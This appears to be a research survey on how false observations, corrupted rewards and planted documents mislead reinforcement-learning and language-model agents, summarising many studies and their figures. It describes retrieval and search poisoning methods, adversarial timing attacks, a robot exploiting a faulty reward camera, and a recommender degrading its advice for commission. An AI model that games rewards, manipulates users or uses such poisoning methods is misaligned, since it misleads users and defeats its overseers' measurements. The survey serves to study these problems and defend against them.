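An irreversible action removes the chance to use later observations. Suppose a program tidies an archive by deleting duplicate files. Deleting a duplicate gains 1 point, but deleting the only copy of a file loses 100. The program should delete a file only if the probability that it is a duplicate is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If the archive keeps backups and restoring a file loses 5 points, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

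Suppose a file has a 95 per cent chance of being a duplicate, but a false log entry raises the program's estimate to 99.9 per cent. Without backups, the program deletes the file. It should have left the file alone, because deleting has an expected utility of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05. With backups, deleting has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it was the right choice anyway and the false entry does no harm.

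The false entry can also cause the program to skip a check. Suppose a full comparison of the files reduces utility by 0.2 points and always gives the right answer. At the true probability, comparing first has an expected utility of 0.75, which makes it the best option with or without backups. At the false probability of 99.9 per cent, the expected benefit of comparing appears to be less than 0.2 points, even without backups. The program therefore deletes the file without comparing, and the decision loss is 4.8 points if there are no backups.

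An irreversible mistake usually does more harm if it comes early. A robot that earns a point for each of 100 steps loses about 90 points if it breaks its only wheel at step 10, but only about 10 if it does so at step 90. A mistake that is easy to undo can also do a lot of harm if nobody notices it. The firm with the unused software could have cancelled in any month, but it lost $1,980 because nothing prompted it to look again. Backups likewise help only if somebody notices the missing file while the backup still exists.

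### Altered observations

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. To test how such an agent handles false inputs, researchers alter what it observes while leaving the real situation unchanged. In a video game, the score still depends on what really happens, so researchers can use it to measure how much reward the agent loses, not just whether its choices change.

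Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested two attacks on agents playing Atari games, using five games in all. The first disturbed the agents' observations only at selected steps, about a quarter of the total, and reduced their rewards as much as disturbing every step. The second tried to steer the agent into a particular state of the game and succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

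The timing of false observations matters because the margin between the best and second-best actions varies during a game. In tennis, the position of the racket hardly matters while the ball is flying away from it. Suppose 5 steps of a 100-step game have a margin of 20 points and the other 95 have a margin of 0.1. Suppose also that each false observation makes the agent take the second-best action without affecting later steps. If a fault strikes 5 steps at random, the agent loses about 5.5 points on average. If a manipulator picks the 5 important steps, the agent loses 100 points, although 95 per cent of the observations are accurate in both cases.

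*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes attacks that achieve the same effects as Lin and colleagues' method while altering fewer steps. They needed one to three steps rather than five or six in Atari games, and one rather than about 80 in a driving simulator. An agent's average accuracy over a whole run is therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand an attacker who can choose when to interfere.

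*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) defines the worst case exactly. For each true state, the adversary can choose from a set of false observations, such as images that differ only slightly from the real one. The agent acts on the false observation, but the next state depends on the true one. The worst adversary chooses the observations that minimise the agent's total payoff over the whole task, so it may lead the agent to take an action that looks harmless now but causes a large loss later.

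In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state that is best from every starting state. When an adversary can alter what the agent observes, there may be no such rule. Suppose a robot must turn left at junction A and right at junction B, and the adversary can make either junction look like the other. Always turning left works at A but fails at B, and always turning right does the opposite. Choosing the turn by how the junction looks fails at both, because the adversary can swap their appearances. A robot that remembers its route could tell the junctions apart without relying on how they look.

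A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), alternates between training an adversary and training the agent. The adversary learns which false observations most reduce the agent's payoff while the agent's rule stays fixed. The agent then learns to cope with that adversary. As with robust optimisation, the agent prepares only for the kinds of false observation that the designers allowed.

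### Corrupted rewards

A false observation misleads an agent about its situation, whereas a false reward during training changes what the agent learns to pursue. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each box that a camera counts as correctly stacked. The camera over bay 1 has a smear on its lens, which it miscounts as five stacked boxes an hour. In bay 2, the robot can earn three points an hour by stacking boxes. It learns to wait in bay 1, where it earns five points an hour without stacking any.

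Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define the problem as learning to optimise the true reward when the reward data may be corrupt. They consider this harder than learning from noisy rewards, because the observed reward may be wrong on average. Collecting more data does not remove such an error, just as it did not in the case of the manufacturer who inflated a treatment's estimate.

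The effect can also continue after its cause is removed. Cleaning the lens restores the robot's view, which corrects its behaviour if the smear appeared only after training. But a robot that trained with the smear and has stopped learning will still wait in bay 1. Its beliefs about the boxes may be accurate, so testing what it knows would not reveal the problem.

Besides faulty measurements, Everitt and colleagues discuss bugs in the program that evaluates the agent, deceived supervisors, and agents that take over their own reward channel. Reward data alone may not show whether bay 1 is corrupt or really is the best place to work. They therefore compare ways of giving the agent other evidence about what is valuable. They judge two to be safest, learning values from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a supervisor evaluates only some of the agent's experience. They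 prefer these methods because the agent can get feedback about the same place from more than one source. For example, if an inspector elsewhere can report on bay 1, the robot doesn't have to rely on the smeared camera alone.

### Language models in noisy worlds

Long tasks test whether an LLM agent notices that an earlier input was false. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a grid puzzle. The agent had to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door, but could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. Each game had an observation error rate between 0 and 20 per cent per cell and a movement failure rate between 0 and 10 per cent. The environment also changed during play. The agent could spend energy to see further or reveal hidden cells.

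Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2 won 48 per cent of its games on the smallest grid, 40 per cent on the middle one and 26 per cent on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro won 50, 28 and 38 per cent. Qwen3, running without extended reasoning, won one of its 150 games. With 50 games, a success rate near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The results also don't show that the effects of false observations built up, since larger grids have longer routes and more time for other disruptions.

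A separate test varied only the observation noise. Moderate noise seemed to improve the results of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3 Flash did worse at higher levels. But each score came from only five games, so a single win or loss changed it by 20 percentage points. The models' strategies differed more clearly. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves gathering information than the other leading models did. It did not win most often, but its successful games were the shortest, averaging 42 steps on the largest grid, compared with 85 for GPT-5.2.

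Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, made this kind of checking a separate stage. Their system, InfoSeeker, asks a language model to plan test actions before it plans the task, then to summarise what the tests revealed. In one task, a robot arm always stops a fixed distance from the commanded position. An agent that trusts the controls misses the target every time, but one test movement can reveal the error and let the agent correct for it in every later command.

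The table gives success rates within 100 steps for InfoSeeker and for the best of four other planning methods.

| Fault | Gemini Flash 2.0, best other method | Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other method | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm off by a fixed distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot's direction controls reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Wrong labels on paint tubes | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
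| Unknown stock when building several stacks of blocks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

On the robot arm without the fault, InfoSeeker and the strongest other methods all succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, so the low scores with the fault came from failing to detect it. In a simpler block-stacking task, telling the other methods that the environment was uncertain raised their best score only from 22 to 28 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for InfoSeeker. But InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative when the model had to build several stacks, and it failed most of the time when labels were wrong. Fang and Ke describe their tests as small and hand-made, and report that the summaries sometimes contained misleading conclusions, which then became false inputs to the next plan.

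An agent must also judge how much one new result should change its mind. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five language models chose batches of experiments, and the results came from seven existing datasets. If an agent updates correctly, nobody can predict from its current belief whether that belief will rise or fall next. The models' beliefs moved too far in response to new data and then tended to move back, especially after the first batch. Another language model estimated these beliefs from the agents' written reasoning.

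The models also kept choosing experiments close to those already in their prompts, although they mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces. Removing the history from the prompt restored exploration. A false early result could therefore distort both a model's beliefs and its choice of experiments that might correct them, though Akke and colleagues did not plant false results to test this. They also cite a conflicting 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, in which open-source models did no worse when the researchers randomly shuffled the outcomes. Those models seem to have ignored the outcomes whether they were true or false.

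### Lessons from an unlucky run

Some LLM agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next. The lesson can mislead even if every fact in it is true. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented situations. In each situation, an agent could use either of two tools for a recurring job such as sending invoices. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, the better tool succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent.

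If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 90 to 89.7 per cent, so that failure should hardly matter. Nakayashiki wrote an account of a previous run in which the agent had sensibly chosen the better tool, and assigned the run either a success or a chance failure. A model wrote a lesson from this account. In a new session, the same model saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one stored note, then chose a tool for the next run.

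After a chance failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time if the note was a lesson from that failure. The rate was 0.4 per cent both when the note was an irrelevant fact and when it was a lesson from a successful run. The lesson from the failure gave the models no new evidence, since all of them could already see the failure and the log. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson had almost no effect, and the models chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of reading about the failure twice.

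The people in Baron and Hershey's study also judged decisions by their results, but the models made this error in only one direction. When the previous agent had chosen the worse tool and been lucky, the models repeated its mistake in 0.4 per cent of choices, compared with 0.3 per cent when the note was irrelevant.

Most of the lesson's effect came from situations where the log had no information on whether failures were independent. The effect was about 18 percentage points in those situations, and 4 where each failure was marked in the log as a one-off. Switching tools is more defensible without that information, because a recent failure might mean the tool has broken. The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39 per cent of the time after reading the failure lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

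Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, which lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. The other used the same instructions after both successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15 and 18 per cent.

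The harm from such a mistake depends on how long the agent keeps the lesson. In runs that follow a chance failure, choosing the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time adds between 2 and 5 failures per 100 runs. If each new lesson replaced the last, a wrong switch would usually last for one run, because the models almost always chose the better tool after a run with the worse one, whether that run had failed or succeeded. An agent that keeps all its lessons might keep reading a bad one for months. Nakayashiki's models read one lesson and made one choice, so the experiment did not test whether later lessons would correct a bad one.

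## What false information does to the answers of language models

Researchers test how false information affects a language model by asking it a question with a known answer, first alone and then with a false text. If the model's answer changes from right to wrong, the false information may have caused the change. But any extra text might have distracted the model, so a good experiment also needs control texts. Most of these experiments measure accuracy rather than decision loss.

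### Relevant and irrelevant falsehoods

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared false passages with four kinds of control text. It tested three models that anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on 1,142 questions. Some questions were factual, some asked whether an action was morally acceptable, and the rest asked the model to complete a sentence using common sense. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote passages that pointed to a wrong answer.

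| Text added to the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| False passage about the question | fell by 12 to 43 percentage points |
| False passage written for another question | changed by at most 6 points, with one exception |
| Unrelated passage from Wikipedia | changed by at most 6 points |
| Meaningless filler of similar length | changed by at most 6 points |
| True passage about the question | rose |

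GLM-4.7-Flash was the exception, losing 19 points on the moral questions when given a false passage written for a different question. All the moral questions have the same two possible answers, so an argument that one act is wrong may have affected the model's answer about another.

Writing style made little difference. Rewriting the false claim in any of eight styles, including clickbait, rumour and propaganda, changed the odds of an error by no more than about a third. Whether a passage supported a wrong answer mattered much more, and many passages did not. Two other language models checked the passages, and only 37 per cent of those for the moral questions passed both tests. The passages that passed lowered accuracy on those questions by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 for the full set. The averages in the table therefore understate the effect of a false passage that does support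 a wrong answer.

The instructions presented each passage as extra information and gave no hint that it might be false. Following a false passage is clearly a mistake on a factual question, and losses were smallest on those questions, at 12 to 16 points. It is harder to say whether following the passage is a mistake on a common-sense question. Suppose a model must complete the sentence "Tom phoned Raj about the leak because ___ was a plumber". Common sense favours Raj. If an added passage describes Tom as a plumber and Raj as a florist, a careful reader might well choose Tom, because no facts outside the story contradict the passage. Becker and colleagues recognised this problem and did not require passages for these questions to contradict the right answer.

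### When a passage contradicts what the model knows

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly without help. This ruled out the possibility that a model followed a false passage because it didn't know the answer. The study covered 12 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several sizes of Llama 3, and drew its facts mostly from the public database Wikidata.

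After reading one false passage, each model could choose its earlier answer, the false answer, an irrelevant answer, "unsure" or "not in the options", so it did not have to pick either of the first two. All the models relied on their own knowledge over the passage less than 20 per cent of the time. When they also read a true passage, they generally favoured it over the false one, and larger models did so more strongly.

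Some of the false passages contradicted a fact directly. Others gave a different answer with a date in the future, or described a different person or thing with the same name. Accepting an answer with a future date is not obviously a mistake, because the model often cannot tell a real change from an invented one.

The same models did better when Peng and colleagues asked them whether a passage was misinformation. GPT-4o labelled as misinformation 91 per cent of the passages that directly contradicted a single fact it had learned, and 88 per cent of those that contradicted a fact it had not. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the figures were only 19 and 17 per cent. But these scores count only false passages, so a model that labelled everything misinformation would score 100 per cent. On facts they had learned, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 73 per cent and the 7-billion version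 14 per cent, probably just because the smaller model labelled passages as misinformation more often, whether or not they were false.

Peng and colleagues also tried to improve detection by giving the model a second text to compare with the passage. The model looks up the passage's main subject on Wikipedia, writes its own account, and then decides which of the two texts is more likely to be misinformation. This raised the smallest Llama 3 model's score on simple factual errors from 18 to 71 per cent. However, one of the two texts was always the false passage, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored only 41 per cent.

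### False equations

A model can check an equation in a maths problem without an outside source. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 400 problems with plausible but wrong equations added. For example, a user might ask how many pencils are in 3 boxes of 12 and include the line "3 + 12 = 15".

The table shows results for six of the models. Feng and colleagues scored each model only on problems that it had already solved once without the false equations. The first column gives each model's accuracy on a second attempt at those problems, again without the false equations.

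| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, with an instruction to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |

The first column is the control for random variation in the models' answers. Mixtral-8×7B failed on 74 per cent of its problems with false equations. It would have failed on 23 per cent without them, so the false equations account for the other 51 percentage points.

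By default, the models may have taken the equations as part of the task. When Feng and colleagues told them to follow all the information they received, accuracy was close to the default for most of them, at 82.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 53.9 per cent for Llama-3.2-90B. Feng and colleagues point out that following a strange equation can even be right, since 7 + 1 = 10 is correct in base eight. The models no longer had this reason to follow the equations when the instructions told them to correct errors, yet accuracy remained well below that in the first column. They corrected the equations properly in 48 per cent of cases, missed some errors or added new ones in 35 per cent, and corrected nothing in 17 per cent. Llama-3.2-1B did worse with the instruction than without it because it made many more faulty corrections.

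Feng and colleagues inserted a true correction at different points in the reasoning of three Llama models. The correction helped most at the first step, where it roughly doubled the accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter model. After the first tenth of the steps, it could leave the smallest model less accurate than it was without a correction.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrected the false equation. Its accuracy on problems with false equations rose from 85.6 to 95.1 per cent, or to 95.7 per cent with the instruction as well. On problems without false equations, its accuracy fell from 98.0 to 95.3 per cent. At these rates, the training improves overall accuracy only if more than about 22 per cent of problems contain false equations. The comparison is somewhat biased against the fine-tuned model, because the original model had already solved every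 test problem.

### Mixtures of true and false documents

A document search usually returns several documents, some of which may be true. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave each model three passages per question and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong.

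| False passages out of three | Correct answers lost by GPT-4o | Correct answers lost by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

Three supposedly true passages overturned 38 per cent of GPT-4o's 74 correct answers (first row). Replacing all three with false passages raised this to 57 per cent, a difference of only 14 answers. Replacing just one added only 3 lost answers, which could easily be chance.

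Yigit-Sert took the true passages from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and some may not have answered the question. A model told to use them could have repeated something accurate but irrelevant. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model wrote the true passages specifically to support the right answer, and accuracy rose. Yigit-Sert also counted any answer that did not state the correct fact as wrong, so a model that became more cautious after reading conflicting passages would get the same score as one that repeated the false claim.

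A false document can affect an answer only if the search program finds it. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, planted false documents in collections of text and tested 432 versions of a retrieval system. The versions combined two sets of questions, three search methods, three settings for the number of documents retrieved, three database arrangements, four ways of splitting documents into chunks, and two language models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B.

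The search method had the largest effect on whether a false document appeared in the results. Searching by following links between related documents lowered the chance by 17 percentage points compared with matching words, and searching by comparing meanings lowered it by 4 points. Part of these reductions may come from how Pereira and colleagues wrote the false documents. Each one began with a sentence containing the question and repeated its key terms, which makes a document easier to find by matching words. An attacker who knew that a system used another method could write for that method instead.

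Pereira and colleagues found that retrieving five documents instead of two raised the chance of including a false one by 9 percentage points. A longer list is bound to include false documents more often, but it can also include more true ones, so the answer need not become less accurate. Adding a second, clean database pushed the false documents about 1.7 places down the list on average. Planting false documents in the second database too almost cancelled this benefit. The arrangement of databases and the choice of language model also had a major effect on how often the final answer repeated the false claim.

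### One false article at the top of a search

In the experiments described so far, the model read whatever the researchers or a search program supplied. An agent that can search for itself may find better evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites and wrote 587 questions about them. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. In half of the runs, they added one false article on the subject of the question as the first result of the agent's first search.

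| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

GPT-5, the newest of these models, dates from August 2025. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so their results are no evidence about the effect of the false article. Each model answered every question ten times in each condition, so chance is very unlikely to explain the differences between conditions for the other four models.

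In one example, the agent had to find the maximum penalty under an invented law. Four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, and one planted article gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read only the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

Because the law was invented, the agent knew nothing about it and had to compare sources. Suppose it considers only these two figures, starts with no preference between them, and assumes that each article is independently right 80 per cent of the time. After reading only the planted article, it should be 80 per cent confident in $8.7 million. After reading all five, it should be more than 98 per cent confident in $2.5 million. But the planted article also explained the disagreement by claiming that the lower figure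 came from an early draft of the law. An agent that believed this could dismiss the four true articles as copies of the same mistake.

The agents hardly searched more when the planted false article was present, although more searching might have exposed it. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and readings per question with the article and 6.5 without it, but could have used up to 100 rounds.

Shah and Ozgur also tested people on 50 questions from one of the worlds, using the same search program. People scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it, so the questions were answerable. The scores are less useful for comparing people with models, because the instructions warned people that some articles might be plausible but false. Each question also came up in both conditions, so a participant might have remembered an answer from the first attempt.

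Shah and Ozgur always placed the article first in the results, so their experiment also cannot show that its position made it so effective. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that models rely too much on the top result. They did not test a harmless article in the same position, so they cannot separate the effect of the false claims from any effect of adding an article at the top.

### False documents in research reports

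Some agents carry out dozens of searches and then write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such open-source programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three 2026 models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a false conclusion and planted documents supporting it among the search results. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it rather than just mentioning it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports and disagreed with human judges on about 1 in 300.

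With one planted document, 54.7 per cent of the reports adopted the false conclusions, compared with none when no documents were planted. The conclusions were too specific for a model to reach by accident. One task, for example, was to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst. The false conclusion recommended a software command that does not exist and claimed that 92 per cent of research groups had adopted it. The comparison shows that the planted documents caused the adoptions, but it does not measure how accurate the reports were otherwise.

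Adding more documents made little difference. The average was 61.0 per cent with three and 58.3 per cent with five, even though the documents appeared to come from different institutions. Real web pages do not discuss a newly invented command, so they may not contradict it directly. The agent's best clue is that the command is missing from other sources that should mention it.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the position of the false documents within a list of search results. Reports adopted the documents' conclusion 66.2 per cent of the time when the documents were at the top and 64.5 per cent when they were at the bottom. The small difference counts against Shah and Ozgur's hypothesis about top results, but in their test the agents saw only titles and short extracts before choosing which article to open, which could give the first result an advantage.

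The stage at which the false documents appeared mattered far more. When they appeared in the first search, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 85.5 per cent when they appeared only in the last search before the agent wrote its report. An agent that meets a false claim early may later find evidence against it, or may leave it out as it gathers other material.

The documents' apparent source also affected the results. The first column of figures in the table gives the average for the six combinations of program and model, and the second gives the results for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

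| Apparent source | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper, prestigious institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Research paper, middling institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Research paper, obscure source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, prestigious institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, prestigious institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, prestigious institution | 37.5% | 28% |

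Considering a document's source makes sense when its label is genuine, but Zhu and colleagues made up the labels as well as the documents, and a manipulator could do the same. They also tested Gemini differently, because they could not alter its search results. They supplied the false documents through the channel meant for a user's own files, which an agent has more reason to trust than pages from the open web.

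Programs differed partly because some found false documents more often than others. With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow's reports adopted the conclusion in 76 per cent of tasks and WebThinker's in 55 per cent. Most of this gap arose because DeerFlow found at least one false document in 94 per cent of tasks and WebThinker in 72 per cent. When they found one, DeerFlow adopted the conclusion 81 per cent of the time and WebThinker 76 per cent.

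### Warnings and checks

The simplest defence is a warning. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling models that the extra information might be unreliable, and measured its effect in groups of three models that discussed a question before answering. When all three had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points if the group voted, and by up to 28 if it used the last speaker's answer. When the passage was true and the group voted, the warning caused no measurable loss of accuracy. A single model might respond differently, since these models could also read each other's arguments.

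A warning is not enough in every setting. Shah and Ozgur told the agents to be sceptical, because some articles might contain errors or fabrications, and to compare several sources where possible. GPT-5 still fell to 18 per cent. Shah and Ozgur did not test the agents without this advice, so it may have helped a little.

Zhu and colleagues tested a longer warning on DeerFlow. It told the agent to use a claim as fact only if a primary source or several independent, reliable sources supported it, and to qualify or omit any claim with weaker support. They also tried having a second agent check each important claim in the finished report.

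| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Warning | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but not for Intern-S1-Pro, where the rate was 62 per cent with both, 57 with the warning alone and 58 with the check alone. With 100 tasks, differences that small could be due to chance. The rates also don't show how many true claims the defences removed, so a defence that made the agent delete almost everything would score very well.

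The second agent searched the same results as the first, including the false documents, so it could find the false claim again and treat it as confirmation. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with access to search all classified as false. The five included the three models that later adopted many of the same claims in their reports. This shows that a model can reject a document when its only task is to check it, and still rely on the same document when writing a report. The models' perfect record on these documents does not measure how well they detect false documents in general, because Zhu and colleagues discarded any document that a model failed to catch.

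## What false information does to the choices of language-model agents

When a language-model agent repeats a false claim, the claim affects the user only if it also changes what the agent buys, recommends or plans. Whether it does depends partly on how closely the agent's actions follow its beliefs. Researchers have mostly measured this with accurate inputs.

### Do these agents act on their beliefs?

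*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models customers who decide in turn whether to visit a restaurant of unknown quality. Each customer sees what earlier customers did and gets a private recommendation of known reliability. Visiting a bad restaurant is as great a loss as missing a good one, so the threshold for visiting is a 50 per cent chance that the restaurant is good.

Suppose earlier customers' choices make it 60 per cent likely that a restaurant is good, and the next customer receives a bad recommendation. If recommendations are right 70 per cent of the time, the customer's belief that the restaurant is good falls to 39 per cent and the customer stays away. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, the belief falls only to 55 per cent and the customer goes anyway. Arghal and colleagues show that a recommender that earns a commission on every visit can therefore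 gain by making its advice less accurate when customers already think the restaurant is probably good, and would sometimes do so. In their simulations with language models as both recommender and customers, the recommender's strategy broadly followed the theory, but deviations suggested that the models were not updating their beliefs by the rules of probability.

More direct measurements find that agents' actions often don't match their beliefs. Okcu and colleagues measured this belief-action gap in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, over 200 runs of a grid puzzle. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it could see the whole map at every step. The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with *probes*, simple programs trained to predict facts such as its position from the model's internal activity. They estimated its values by giving each position in the puzzle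 a score and choosing the scores that best explained its moves.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. On this scale, if one move scores 1 point more than another, the fitted model is about 2.7 times as likely to make it. Reasoning did not make the agent's position easier for the probes to read. On positions they had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact location 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after it. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where the probes were right both before and after reasoning.

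These figures are rough because the estimated values explain the model's behaviour poorly. On new positions, they predicted 29 per cent of moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions. Some of the measured gap may come from errors in the scores. Some more direct evidence comes from three cases where the agent walked into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues asked, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked.

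A large gap does not necessarily mean a worse outcome, because the gap is calculated from the agent's own beliefs rather than the truth, as with the manager who salted contrary to a false belief. The calculation also uses the agent's own values, so an agent whose past moves suggest that it likes corners can sit in one for the whole game and have no gap.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move followed the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activity had only a limited effect. A false sentence in an agent's working notes might therefore change its action even when the agent still has accurate information about its situation.

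Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes to estimate the beliefs of three open models playing games with hidden information, including a form of poker. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs. Playing the best response to the probes' estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. But when Sobotka and colleagues wrote these estimates into the prompt, the models did not play consistently better, partly because they tended to choose certain action letters.

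One game in the study shows how a choice can be wrong whatever the agent believes about its opponent. If the opponent plays A, the model gets 4.2 points for playing A and 9.6 for B. If the opponent plays B, it gets 4.4 for A and 7.9 for B. B is always better against an opponent with a fixed strategy, so a false belief about the opponent should not change the choice. Yet the player chooses A in rounds 2 and 8 of the history in the sample prompt.

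The 95 per cent figure depends on what counts as a belief. Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes to predict the truth and define a belief as the most accurate information that a simple probe can extract. A model may hold information in this sense without being able to use it.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. This method requires no probes or assumptions about a model's values. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40 per cent chance of illness and treats half of them. If 25 of the treated patients are ill but only 15 of the others, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in tasks covering four medical settings, but they were small for the strongest models, whose stated probabilities were a fairly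 good guide to their decisions.

### Choices made on altered evidence

Beliefs predict actions only imperfectly, so some experimenters alter the evidence and record the choice itself. In *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave people and LLM agents a decision with a known right answer and a retrieval system to help them make it. The manipulated version of the system drew on false sources and was told to slant its presentation of what it found. This lowered the share of right decisions by up to 50 percentage points for people and up to 28 for agents. Because the manipulation combined false sources with slanted presentation, these figures don't isolate the effect of either.

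When new evidence arrived, agents corrected their first decision 93 per cent of the time and people 40 per cent. This helps when the later evidence is accurate, but it could also make agents easy to mislead at the last moment. Agents were worse than people at recognising manipulation. They reported it in 48 per cent of cases where there was none, compared with 30 per cent for people. If one system in ten were manipulated and an agent with a 48 per cent false-alarm rate caught every one, more than four in five of its alarms would still be false.

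Evidence can also change a choice without containing anything false. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) had models read short posts about remote work and then choose a company policy. The posts came from one pool, with equal numbers on each side and equally heated language. After a balanced feed of 50 posts, Llama 3.2-3B chose a remote-first policy in all 50 runs. After a feed with 40 posts in favour of offices and 10 neutral ones, it chose a mix of home and office in 34 of 50 runs. Reordering the balanced posts had no clear effect.

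Gemma 4-e4b chose the mixed policy in all 300 runs, whatever it read. It also chose this policy every time without any posts, so the experiment cannot show whether it took the posts into account but they were too weak to change its choice, or whether it ignored them.

Usman then tested seven open models on six decisions with 45 posts each. The options were scored from 0 for the most office-centred to 2 for the most remote. Granite 4's choice of work policy differed by one point between office-leaning and remote-leaning feeds, while LFM2.5's hardly changed. Apertus moved 0.35 points away from the side its feed favoured when choosing how to judge staff performance. The effects varied so much by model and question that their average would be a poor guide to how any one agent would respond.

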